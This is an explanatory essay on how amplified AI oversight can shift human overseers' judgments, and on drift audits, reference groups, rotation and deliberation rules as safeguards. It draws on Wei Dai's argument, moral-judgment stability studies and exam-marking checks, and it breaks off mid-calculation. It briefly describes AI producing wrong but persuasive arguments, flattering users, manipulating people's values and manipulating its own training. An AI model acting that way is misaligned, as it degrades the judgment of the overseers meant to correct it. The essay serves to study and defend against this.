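# Safeguards against AI oversight changing the human overseer: unexposed reference groups, drift audits, rotation and deliberation rules

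## How overseeing AI can change the overseer

AI oversight means deciding which behaviour from an AI system is acceptable, and most of it depends on human judgment. In a common form of training, people compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model on those choices to predict which answer a person would prefer, then adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. People also write the rules that AI graders apply, check samples of the graders' work, and decide whether a model is fit for release. An *overseer* is a person, or an AI model standing in for one, whose judgments decide these questions.

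Suppose a company has trained a system to write research reports, and it writes a sixty-page report on whether a solvent in drinking water damages the kidneys. The reviewer has one afternoon to grade it and no background in toxicology. Working alone, she could tell whether the prose was clear and perhaps whether the argument was coherent, but she would probably give a good grade to a report that was fluent and wrong. So the company gives her an AI assistant, which lists the claims the conclusion depends on, finds the cited studies, marks a dose in the wrong unit, and writes the best objection it can find. She reads this, questions the assistant, and grades the report. The company then uses her grade to train the report-writing system.

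In *amplified oversight*, which much of the literature calls scalable oversight, people use AI help to judge work that they could not judge alone. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a strong version of it. AI systems assist the human overseer, whose part shrinks as training goes on, until several copies of the current AI do the overseeing together. It is hard to tell whether the help improves people's judgments. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of human judges, found it "non-trivial" to give them useful assistance when they can already see the output of an AI that is usually right.

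The work can also change the reviewer. After a year she has graded, say, two hundred reports and read the assistant's remarks on each. Her idea of a good report now comes partly from those remarks. *Exposure* means contact with AI output, whether direct, by reading it or talking to it, or indirect, through other people and texts. A colleague who never opens the assistant but has lunch with her every day has some indirect exposure.

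### Dai's two problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, stated the worry early and bluntly in a short essay, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (GreaterWrong, 2018). Dai starts from two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems. The first is adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a system fail. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds a faint pattern that people can't see. The second is distributional shift, when a system meets inputs unlike those it learned from. Dai sees no reason to think human values are exempt from these weaknesses. People formed their values in a limited range of situations, and outside that range their value judgments may be close to random.

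In the first problem, a well-meaning AI gives people so much power, or puts them in such strange circumstances, that their moral development cannot keep up. Or it offers them something like social media, but stronger, that one part of human motivation cannot resist. In the case closest to the reviewer's situation, someone asks an AI for help with a moral question, and the AI, sincerely trying to help, produces an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai argues more generally that an AI looking hard for whatever people like most is in effect searching for inputs on which their values fail.

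The second problem is deliberate manipulation, in which people use their AI systems to shift other people's values to their own advantage. Dai thinks attackers have the easier job because they can measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values or begun to act in ways that benefit the attacker. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how anyone would do that. Cutting off all outside contact would work, but the ban would have to cover other humans, who may be passing on what some AI told them, and a person that isolated would also stop developing morally. Dai adds that people who are unsure of their values are at a disadvantage, because those who think their values need no further work can tell their AI to block anything that might change them.

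Many cases fall between accident and attack. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on how persuasive AI could shape society, describes an assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters, which its user can check. The user then starts to trust it on questions they can't check, and lets it filter their news and information. The user's values could change this way without anyone intending it. The reviewer's assistant fits this description fairly well.

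### The replies

The people who answered Dai mostly accepted that bad inputs exist. Rohin Shah, who wrote a weekly digest of AI safety research, thought the analogy was weaker than it looked. In his view, humans have explicit reasoning as well as quick intuitions, and some knowledge of what they do and do not know, so they should be able to notice when an input is misleading them. He fully expected intuitive value judgments to go badly wrong outside present-day circumstances, but did not see why explicit reasoning had to fail too.

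Dai replied that explicit reasoning might well reach the right answer given enough time and friendly company, though perhaps only for a small fraction of people, and that it can be wrong for long stretches before then. Intuition and reasoning check each other, but the check fails when both are biased in the same direction, as in motivated thinking, or when confidence in one overrides the other. Dai offered Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where some humans overcame this check in others, and did not expect it to hold against stronger optimisation. Shah agreed on balance that wrong but very persuasive arguments probably exist, but found the case less clear than in machine learning. Human reasoning has worked in circumstances far from those in which it evolved, while classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they trained on.

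Christiano asked what the analogy added beyond the fact that people behave badly on some inputs. He accepted that fact, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone, but he thought the available remedies were quite different from those for security flaws in machine-learning systems. (A developer can retrain a classifier on thousands of pictures that fooled it, but can't do the same with a human reviewer.) Dai replied that the analogy had made the problem seem larger. Dai had earlier thought of human failures as something like software bugs that appear in rare edge cases. The analogy suggested instead that people behave sensibly only on a small, hard-to-define range of inputs, and badly on many inputs outside it.

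Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already described the problem as a special case of "corrupt states". Kosoy works on delegative reinforcement learning, in which, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2019), an algorithm occasionally hands a decision to an external advisor. This approach is clearly vulnerable if the advisor's judgment has failed.

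Participants in the exchange disagreed about how wide a range of situations people can judge sensibly, and none of them had measurements. The answer matters a great deal for reviewers. If human judgment fails only in rare situations, ordinary grading will seldom involve them. If the sensible range is small, a long career in amplified oversight is risky for the reviewer, because amplified oversight is meant to have people review work beyond their experience.

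Shah was less convinced that deliberate corruption deserved separate treatment. In his digest, the Alignment Newsletter, he grouped it with the general danger of competing superintelligent AI systems, alongside something like the present risk of nuclear war, and said he would rather the world never got into that situation. Dai answered that even if such systems learned to cooperate, the terms would reflect the earlier balance of power, which would already favour people with simple, fixed values.

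### An experiment on faces and dots

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) shifted people's judgment using only a dull task and a slightly inaccurate AI. Fifty people viewed arrays of twelve faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but the participants called 53% of them sad. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it called 65% of new arrays sad. The bias grew because the human answers were noisy, and when there is little pattern in the labels, a network can improve its score by favouring the more common one. When they trained the network on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it called every array sad.

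Fifty new people then did the task. On their own, they called 49.9% of arrays sad. For the next 300 arrays, each person answered, saw the network's answer, and could then switch. They switched in about a third of the disagreements. Their first answers also changed, from 50.7% sad in the first block of fifty arrays to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that array, so they had adopted its bias toward sad rather than deferring to it on a particular case.

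When other participants' answers replaced the network's, people switched their answers in only 11% of disagreements, and their first answers did not detectably change. The comparison is a little uneven because the human partners answered "sad" less often than the network did, about 55% of the time. Glickman and Sharot therefore swapped the labels. People who believed the network was another person ended up answering "sad" 55.3% of the time, and people who believed that human answers came from an AI ended up at 54.6%. Both the content of the answers and the belief that an AI had given them contributed.

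In Glickman and Sharot's second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right, working in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one, and one that overestimated by about 25 points. People's own estimates were 0.6 points too high on average at the start and 2.7 points too high after working with the biased algorithm. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The researchers measured equal influence from the biased and accurate algorithms, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. A reviewer's sincere report that the assistant has not changed her standards is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't.

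AI can also shift people's judgments without conversation. In a third experiment, people briefly saw pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that made 85% of them White men. Participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that looked at fractals showed no such rise.

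This evidence all comes from perceptual and social psychology, and applying it to someone who grades toxicology reports is an inference. The reviewer's task mostly lacks an answer key, unlike the tasks with faces and dots. Glickman and Sharot also left open whether the effect lasts. Later work is closer to moral matters. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 *Science* paper in which Cheng and colleagues found that flattering, agreeable AI can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and that it made them trust the AI more. If that holds for overseers, their satisfaction with an assistant could rise while their judgment gets worse.

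### Drift, learning and corruption

*Drift* is a lasting, directional change, for better or worse, in an overseer's judgments of the same cases. A bad afternoon does not count because it does not last, and plain inconsistency does not count because it has no direction. Moral judgments vary a fair amount even when nobody is influencing them. The cases have to be the same because a reviewer who fails more reports this year than last may just have had worse reports.

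The same change in the reviewer's grades can come from learning or from corruption. Suppose she now marks down any report that states its conclusion without qualification. This drift is *learning* if it comes from better information or better reasoning, for example because the assistant has repeatedly shown her that such conclusions were based on too little data. It is *corruption* if it comes from manipulation, fatigue, habit or some other cause that gives no good reason for the change. For example, she may have grown so used to the assistant's cautious phrasing that an unqualified sentence now looks careless to her.

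One commenter doubted that a person's values could go wrong at all, because if they are the standard, there is nothing to judge them against. Dai had no definition of corrupted values, but suggested that values someone learned in familiar situations, or can back with deep philosophical reasons, seem less arbitrary than values caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. This rough contrast makes the idea of corruption intelligible but leaves many cases in between unclear. For example, people in the face experiment ended up further from the truth, though they had some reason to change their judgments. As Glickman and Sharot point out, learning from a source that one believes to be superior can be perfectly rational. Sorting such cases requires evidence of why a judgment changed, as well as that it did.

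### The proposed safeguards

Dai suggested that AI should learn from idealised humans, people who live in a safe and familiar environment with their basic needs met. The AI would disregard real people's preferences as corrupted if they moved away from those of the idealised humans. Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter that he would often trust people with a stake in a situation over people reasoning about it from afar. He hoped instead to prevent these problems by training the humans who supervise AI.

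Drift audits, reference groups and runnable snapshots are ways to detect change in overseers, while rotation and deliberation rules are meant to prevent it. In a drift audit, overseers judge a fixed set of old cases again, and an auditor compares their new answers with a dated record of their earlier ones. A reference group consists of people who stay away from AI output and judge the same cases as the overseers, so that the two groups' judgments can be compared. A runnable snapshot is a frozen model of an overseer that judges new cases as that person would have at an earlier date. Rotation moves people off oversight work, or limits their time with AI, before the exposure adds up. Deliberation rules govern how a group of overseers argues and decides, for example by having everyone write down a verdict before anyone speaks.

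No AI laboratory or public institute appears to have announced that it runs any of these safeguards on its own overseers. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists among the institute's research priorities testing oversight methods that scale beyond direct human evaluation, such as debate between AI systems. Its concern is AI agents that manipulate their own training, which is separate from whether the people who use such methods still judge as they did a year ago. A laboratory that has kept its reviewers' old grades could make an inexpensive first attempt at measuring this by having them grade some of the same reports again.

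## How much moral judgments vary without outside influence

Suppose a laboratory has its reviewer grade a hundred of last year's reports again, and 14 of her pass-or-fail verdicts come out differently. That alone doesn't show that a year with the assistant has changed her, because she might have reversed 14 verdicts after a week at the beach. The *noise floor* is the amount by which judgments differ between two occasions when nothing has influenced the judge. If hers is around 14 in a hundred, the laboratory has found nothing. If it is around 2, something has probably happened to her. (And if she normally reverses 14 but this time reverses only 2, she may simply have remembered her old grades.)

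There seems to be no published measurement of how much the moral judgments of people who oversee AI vary without outside influence. The closest substitute comes from moral psychology studies that asked the same people the same questions several times without trying to influence them in between. The participants still talked to friends and read the news, so they were only approximately free of outside influence.

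### Trolleys and kidneys

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) used sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which a character can save several people by causing one person's death. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Participants from an online pool, nearly all of them in the UK, rated the proposed action in six dilemmas on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. They did this three times, at intervals of 6 to 8 days. The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds so that fewer people would recognise the stories. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, 288 participants remained for the first two rounds and 241 for all three.

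The *test-retest correlation*, which is the correlation between the same people's answers to the same questions on two occasions, was 0.66 between the first two rounds. About 49% of ratings changed. About 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning that the participant switched between thinking the character should act and thinking the character should not. These crossings covered 3.6 points on average, so most were not small shifts around the midpoint, "neither". Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% of ratings crossed. The crossings were spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a few careless ones, since 54% of participants crossed the midpoint on at least one of the six dilemmas, but only about one in twenty did so on three or more.

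Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared judgments about sacrificial dilemmas with answers to two standard questionnaires about moral views. On three measures, the two kinds of judgment were about as stable as each other, even though sacrificial dilemmas are designed to be hard.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney, a decision that real institutions have to make. They ran up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of imaginary patients. They repeated six of the pairs in every session, disguising them by swapping the patients' places on the screen and shuffling the order of their features. In one pair, Patient A would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years, while Patient B would gain 20 years and had waited three.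 The patients also differed in weight, expected working hours and elderly dependents. Participants as a group chose Patient A 53% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues counted how often each person departed from their own more common choice. In the larger of their two experiments, with 52 people analysed, this happened less than 1% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed and 12 to 14% of the time on the three pairs that divided people. In the smaller experiment, with 19 people, the figure was 10% on the one pair that divided participants to the same extent. The paper's abstract gives a wider range for controversial cases, 10 to 18%.

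Carelessness doesn't explain these figures very well. In the larger experiment, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2% of their answers on the repeated pairs. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice (an average of 13.7 seconds for the pair above, against 9.1 for their usual answer). People were least consistent when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. An auditor could get a very low noise floor by choosing easy cases, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that close cases are the most informative about where a person draws the line.

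Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study on a larger scale. They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, held about two days apart on average. Each patient now had eight features, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Average instability, again meaning how often people departed from their own more common choice, ranged from 6% to 20% across the pairs. It was lowest where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and significantly higher where the features were more evenly split.

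### Did people change how they decide?

Six repeated pairs can show that answers changed, but not whether the person now weighs things differently. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session. The model estimates how much weight the person gave to each feature, such as years on the waiting list, and predicts the person's choice between any two patients. The researchers used the models from two sessions to predict choices for the same 10,000 random pairs, counted how often the predictions matched, and corrected for matches expected by chance. If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the score is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.7. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

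They then divided the participants at the median twice, once by how steady their answers to the repeated pairs were and once by how steady their models were. This gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | What tended to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They began with fairly simple rules and relied more and more on the feature they cared about most |
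| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | They simplified in the same way, from a more complicated start |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | They went on weighing many features, with little change in how |
| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | They used many features and kept changing the weights |

Splitting people at the median puts about half of them on the unsteady side however steady everyone is, so the group sizes don't show how common real change was. Keswani and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.74) between session number and total change in weights for the last group. This is a little weaker as evidence that the group kept changing its weights than it looks, because the total adds each session's change to the previous ones and so can only go up.

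Models fitted to a person's different sessions may also disagree even if the person's judgments haven't changed. Boerstler and colleagues tested this in the earlier study by simulating a chooser who applied the same fixed rules every time. Models fitted to different sessions of this chooser agreed on only about 88% of pairs, because each model had learned from a small sample of choices. Models of a real participant's sessions agreed on about 80%, and models of two different participants on about 74%. More than half of the apparent change within a person could therefore come from the method. The gap between 80% and 88% is still evidence of real variation, and the gap of about six points between same-person and different-person agreement is strikingly small.

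### What the percentages count

The 14% in the trolley study and the 14% for the hardest kidney pair measure different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted how often a person's answers differed between two occasions, while Boerstler and colleagues counted how often a single answer differed from the person's usual one.

A simple error model connects the two. Suppose a person has a usual answer to a case and departs from it with probability *e* on each occasion, independently of what happened on any other. Two occasions disagree if the person departs on the earlier one only, which has probability *e*(1 − *e*), or on the later one only, which has the same probability. (If the person departs both times, the two answers match, at least when there are only two options.) So the probability *d* that two occasions disagree is

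*d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*).

If *e* is 10%, judgments on two occasions disagree 18% of the time. Solving for *e* gives *e* = (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2, so a disagreement rate *d* of 14% implies that *e* is about 7.6%. The table gives *d* and *e* for each of the three studies.

| Study | Departure from usual answer (*e*) | Disagreement between two occasions (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, six dilemmas | about 7.6%, calculated | 14%, measured |
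| Boerstler and colleagues, divisive pairs, larger experiment | 12–14%, measured | 21–24%, calculated |
| Keswani and colleagues, steadiest to least steady pair | 6–20%, measured | 11–32%, calculated |

On a common scale, answers to the divisive kidney pairs were noticeably less consistent than answers to the trolley dilemmas. A laboratory that treated the kidney study's 14% as the normal rate of reversal between two audits would underestimate normal variation and find drift in reviewers who had not changed.

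The calculated figures are rough. The formula assumes that everyone has the same *e*, but people differ a lot, which makes disagreement lower than the formula gives. If half the reviewers never depart from their usual answer and the other half depart 20% of the time, the average *e* is 10%, but answers on two occasions differ 16% of the time rather than 18%. For the hardest of the kidney pairs, accounting for the spread that Boerstler and colleagues measured lowers the calculated disagreement from 24% to about 20%. Working out a person's "usual answer" after the fact causes an error in the other direction, because with few repetitions it makes people look steadier than they are. Someone who tosses a coin for each of six answers has no usual answer, yet will depart from whichever side came up more often only about 34% of the time, rather than 50%.

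The trolley study's coarser scale causes a further mismatch. A rating that moved from "should" to the midpoint, "neither", didn't count as crossing it. About 5 or 6% of ratings moved to the midpoint in the second round, and a similar share moved away from it. If people had had to choose yes or no, some of these changes would probably have been reversals.

The correlation of 0.66 reflects how well people kept their places relative to one another. On the usual assumption that noise is independent from one occasion to the next, about two-thirds of the spread in ratings reflects lasting differences between people and one-third is noise. But if every participant had moved exactly one point toward "should not", the correlation would have been a perfect 1. It is therefore a poor measure of drift on its own, because reviewers who all use the same assistant could easily all move the same way.

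### What a third occasion adds

It takes a third round to distinguish a reviewer who has changed her mind for good from one who happened to answer oddly on one of the first two days. If the change was lasting, her third verdict should match her second. If it was noise and she had only two options, her third verdict is as likely to match her first as her second, because either earlier answer is equally likely to have been the odd one.

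An auditor can use this to estimate how many changes are lasting. Suppose 100 verdicts changed between the first and second rounds, and in the third round 80 of the new verdicts held while 20 went back. If noise produced those 20, it should also have produced about 20 of the verdicts that held. That leaves roughly 60 lasting changes out of 100. The estimate applies only to the group, so an auditor can't use it to identify which 60 verdicts changed lastingly.

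The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey apply similar reasoning to panel surveys, in which the same people answer the same questions over several years. If people have what they call settled dispositions, their answers vary around a fixed point, so first-round answers should resemble third-round answers about as much as second-round ones. If people are updating their views, the resemblance should fade as the rounds get further apart.

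In the trolley study, people who crossed the midpoint on a dilemma between the first two rounds had almost five times the odds of crossing it again before the third, compared with people who had not. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that the changes did not generally persist, but some may have. Under the error model with 14% disagreement, if every change were noise, half of those who crossed once would cross again, compared with about 8% of the others, and the odds would be about eleven times as high. If every change were lasting, the odds would be about equal for the two groups. The observed ratio is between these values, though people who were close to undecided would also lower it, and the study's seven-point scale doesn't fit the model exactly.

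The researchers also asked participants whether they had thought about or discussed the dilemmas between rounds. Nearly half had, but only 16% reported changing their mind about any dilemma as a result, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the midpoint crossings. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the third round's results.

The kidney studies offer some sign of real movement. Keswani and colleagues found that a person's session models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. They also trained a predictive model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on later ones. For the group that was unsteady on both measures, the model's errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four comparisons. Noise alone would make predictions bad from the start but would not make them steadily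 worse. So even over a week or so, with nobody trying to influence them, some people seem to have shifted a little in how they decided. (Which such shifts an auditor should accept as legitimate is a separate problem.)

### When asking again changes the answer

Asking people for their judgments may itself cause some of that movement. In the trolley study, answers were steadier between the second and third rounds than between the first and second. The correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.74, and midpoint crossings fell from 14% to 12%. The data don't show whether this happened because people had worked out what they thought, because they remembered their previous ratings, or because the less reliable participants had dropped out before the third round.

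The kidney participants who simplified their rules raise the same difficulty. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have grown tired and started looking only at the feature that mattered most to them. But people often start with complicated rules for an unfamiliar choice and arrive at simpler, more considered ones with practice. The choices alone look the same in both cases. A reviewer who regrades a familiar set of reports every month could go through either process without any influence from the AI assistant. In that case, an auditor who saw her standards become simpler would be measuring an effect of the audit.

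Researchers can reduce the role of memory by changing names, shuffling features and burying the repeated cases among dozens of new ones, as these studies did, but there is a limit to how much they can safely change. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 719 people in total and found that the format of a question can reverse a moral judgment. When people judged actions one at a time, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. When they judged the two side by side, the order reversed. If a laboratory had its reviewers grade reports singly last year and in pairs this year, it could record a reversal even if their standards had not changed.

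### People who rate AI output

The people in these studies were mostly laypeople answering hypothetical questions over a few days or weeks. The reviewer judges reports for a living, her verdicts have consequences, and the relevant comparison is between her judgments a year apart. Experience might make her more consistent, although Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that several irrelevant influences on lay moral judgments also affect professional philosophers. Keswani and colleagues think that people may change more over longer periods. It is therefore doubtful that a noise floor measured over one week applies to a one-year gap, during which people forget more and have more new experiences.

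*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test closer to the reviewer's task, in which people rated AI output. They chose between two chatbot answers to a question they had once asked, one of which used stored information about them. Ten of them returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when the original preference had been strong and 59%, not far above chance, when it had been slight. If the other 24 comparisons are all counted as reversals, the error model gives an *e* of 20%, as high as for the least steady kidney pair. With ten people and 75 comparisons, the 68% could easily be off by ten points. The judgments were also about personal usefulness rather than right and wrong, although developers use this kind of choice to train models.

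*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines PRISM, an existing dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's preferences.) The paper compares scores that one person gave to the same or nearly the same exchange. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to identical exchanges in which the user says hello and the chatbot offers to help.

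Ghafouri and colleagues connect this to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers to the same political question asked months apart. Such answers are called *non-attitudes* because the person has no opinion but answers anyway. The researchers sorted 44 pairs of inconsistent scores for identical exchanges and classed 57% as non-attitudes, mostly on content such as greetings, where there is little to have an opinion about. Another 32% were judgments that the person had apparently formed on the spot and could reasonably have made differently. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers only sorted pairs that were at least 15 points apart, so these percentages don't show how often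 people lack an opinion.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, has people rate how harmful a request to an AI is. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. If a team of reviewers is tracked by its average and a few erratic, lenient reviewers leave, the team will look stricter the next year even though nobody has changed their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so the laboratory couldn't easily avoid hiring such people.

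Comparing each person with themselves avoids that problem, but developers rarely collect the data for it. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues argue that builders of labelled datasets should measure *intra-annotator agreement* (how often the same person gives the same item the same label twice) as well as the usual agreement between different people. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the most widely used preference datasets seldom have anyone rate the same output again. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that these datasets don't reliably record which rater gave which label. Standard training methods treat differences between ratings as noise around a fixed target, so developers have had little reason to collect this data.

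Repeated ratings cost money, but Ghafouri and colleagues think even a small set of repeated items would be informative. The laboratory could slip a few dozen old reports back into its reviewers' ordinary work after a week or two, and again a few weeks later. It would learn most by doing this with new reviewers, before they have spent much time with the assistant.

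## Comparing overseers with their earlier judgments

Once a laboratory knows how often its reviewers reverse themselves for no particular reason, it can look for changes beyond that rate. For a drift audit, it keeps a dated record of each reviewer, called a *snapshot*, and later has her judge the same fixed cases (the *audit set*) again. Exam organisers have used similar procedures for more than twenty years. To learn from a national test whether this year's pupils write better than earlier ones, they have to rule out that the markers have become more generous.

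### How exam organisers check their markers

In *trend scoring*, current markers score a sample of old answers, and the organisers compare the new scores with the old ones. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. For each question in the check, the software mixes 200 answers from the previous round into the ordinary marking. Everyone who marks those questions must take part, and the scoring guide must be the same as last time.

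Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues report in *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data* (2025) that when markers in 2023 rescored answers from 2019, they gave exactly the original score 88% to 96% of the time on average, depending on the subject and grade. Two markers scoring the same answer in 2023 agreed 94% to 97% of the time. The four-year gap seems to have lowered agreement by a few points, though the comparison isn't exact because the second range covers more questions.

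Exam boards in England use a different check, called seeding. According to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, a government guide, senior examiners choose some answers before marking starts and agree on a mark for each. The boards then mix these "seeds" at random into the real marking, without telling the examiner which they are. An examiner whose mark on a seed falls outside the permitted tolerance may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking, according to *Marking consistency metrics* (2016). American testing programmes call such answers validity papers or validity responses. The programmes may also rescore an unreliable marker's work or dismiss the marker, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*.

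Seeding needs a right answer, and trend scoring compares one year's markers with another year's, who may be different people. A snapshot audit compares a reviewer's judgments with her own earlier ones, so it works even when nobody can say what grade a toxicology report deserves. But without a right answer, the laboratory cannot assume that a changed judgment is a mistake. Exam organisers retrain markers for any departure from the scoring guide, and a laboratory that did the same would train out whatever its reviewers had learned.

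Exam organisers have mostly found little drift. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises research by three of the company's staff, Corey Palermo, Michael Bunch and Kirk Ridge, who used validity responses to track marking on an American multi-state test from 2016 to 2018. Mathematics marking hardly changed, marking of short English answers became slightly harsher, and essay marking became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The researchers estimated the total effect on pupils' scores at less than one point, on scales of 432 to 582 points. In England, *Marking consistency metrics an update* found that markers were about as consistent in 2017 as in 2013.

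We shouldn't expect people who oversee AI to be as steady as exam markers. Markers train on a detailed guide to what earns a point, and supervisors correct them when they stray from it. A reviewer deciding whether a sixty-page report is good enough has far more freedom. The exam results are therefore better evidence that an audit is workable than that overseers' standards stay constant.

### Choosing the cases

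An audit set with equal numbers of reports that the reviewer passed and failed can show drift where there is none. Suppose she passed 75 of 100 reports and failed 25, and on a second reading noise flips 14 verdicts, 7 in each direction. Her pass rate stays at 75%, but the flips affect 28% of the fails and only about 9% of the passes. If the auditor instead takes 50 fails and 50 passes from a larger pile, about 14 fails will become passes and about 5 passes will become fails. Her pass rate on the audit set will rise from 50% to about 59%, although she has not changed, because the fails include a fair number of reports that she would normally pass.

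Trend scoring has the same problem. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) showed that sampling old papers by their score can distort the percentage of agreement and the usual test for a change in the average. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) simulated markers under thousands of conditions, with samples of 50 to 1,000 papers. The usual test raised far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of papers at each score, but it worked well when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original marking.

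If one verdict is rare, a sample with the original mix may contain too few examples of it to learn much from. For a reviewer who fails one report in twenty, an audit set of a hundred would have only five fails. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests pupils across the United States, uses a mixed sample partly for this reason. Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy is to collect a second score for some papers at the time of the original marking. The analyst later takes the papers that first got a particular score and compares their new scores with the original second scores of papers that got the same first score. Any slippage that comes from the sampling appears in both sets of scores and cancels out. In their simulations, this kept false alarms to around 2%, whatever the sample.

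The laboratory's early round of regrading, which measures the noise floor, would also supply these second scores if it covered the audit set.

### Recording verdicts and judging again

A pass or fail verdict doesn't record the reason for it. For years TIMSS markers used two-digit codes, in which the first digit showed the points and the second could show the pupil's method or the misconception behind a wrong answer. A reviewer could similarly record "fail, wrong dose" or "fail, overstated conclusion". If she fails the same reports next year for their tone instead of their doses, the codes will show a change that the verdicts don't. NAEP staff also write down how they settled unfamiliar kinds of answers, so that trainers in later years can apply the same decisions.

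The laboratory then waits before showing people their old cases again. A longer wait makes them more likely to forget their verdicts, but also makes the cases more likely to be out of date. Exam organisers tolerate long gaps. For example, NAEP's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers reading answers from 2012 that markers rescored in 2020. The laboratory should mix the old cases in with new ones, a few at a time, so that they look like ordinary work.

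Everything else about the task should stay the same, and in AI oversight the assistant is the difficult part to keep constant. If the company has updated it during the year, it will make different remarks about the old report, and the reviewer may change her grade because of them even if her own standards haven't changed. The laboratory could save the original remarks and show them again. It could also have her judge without help both times, but it would then be measuring a kind of judgment it doesn't normally use. NAEP staff note that some rounds have no cross-year figures, including the 2008 arts test, which followed a change in scoring procedures, and the 2011 writing test, the first on computer.

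The laboratory should also avoid a refresher course just before the audit. NAEP trains and qualifies its markers on answers from earlier years, which makes sense if the aim is to keep the old standard. A reviewer who has just studied last year's verdicts would move back toward them in time for the audit and might drift away again a month later.

### Forty overseers and a hundred cases

As an illustration, suppose 40 overseers each judge 100 cases and judge them again a year later, which gives 4,000 pairs of verdicts. Noise alone makes 14% of the pairs disagree, 7% in each direction. Participants in the trolley study switched sides at about the same 14% rate. Suppose also that 3% of the overseers' usual verdicts have really changed, all from "unacceptable" to "acceptable".

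Where the usual verdict has not moved, a pair still disagrees 14% of the time. Where it has moved, the pair disagrees 86% of the time, because only noise can now make the two answers match. Overall disagreement is

0.97 × 14% + 0.03 × 86% ≈ 16.2%.

An auditor could easily dismiss a rise from 14% to 16.2%, because the rate in the trolley study varied by about that much from one pair of rounds to the next.

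The acceptance rate is more useful because noise in opposite directions roughly cancels. It rises by about 2.5 points. (It rises by slightly less than 3 because noise blurs the verdicts on both occasions. In the error model from the previous section, the shift shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, or about 0.85.) Each pair contributes +1 if the verdict became "acceptable", −1 if it became "unacceptable", and 0 if it stayed the same. With no drift, these values have a variance of 0.14, so the standard error of the change in the acceptance rate is

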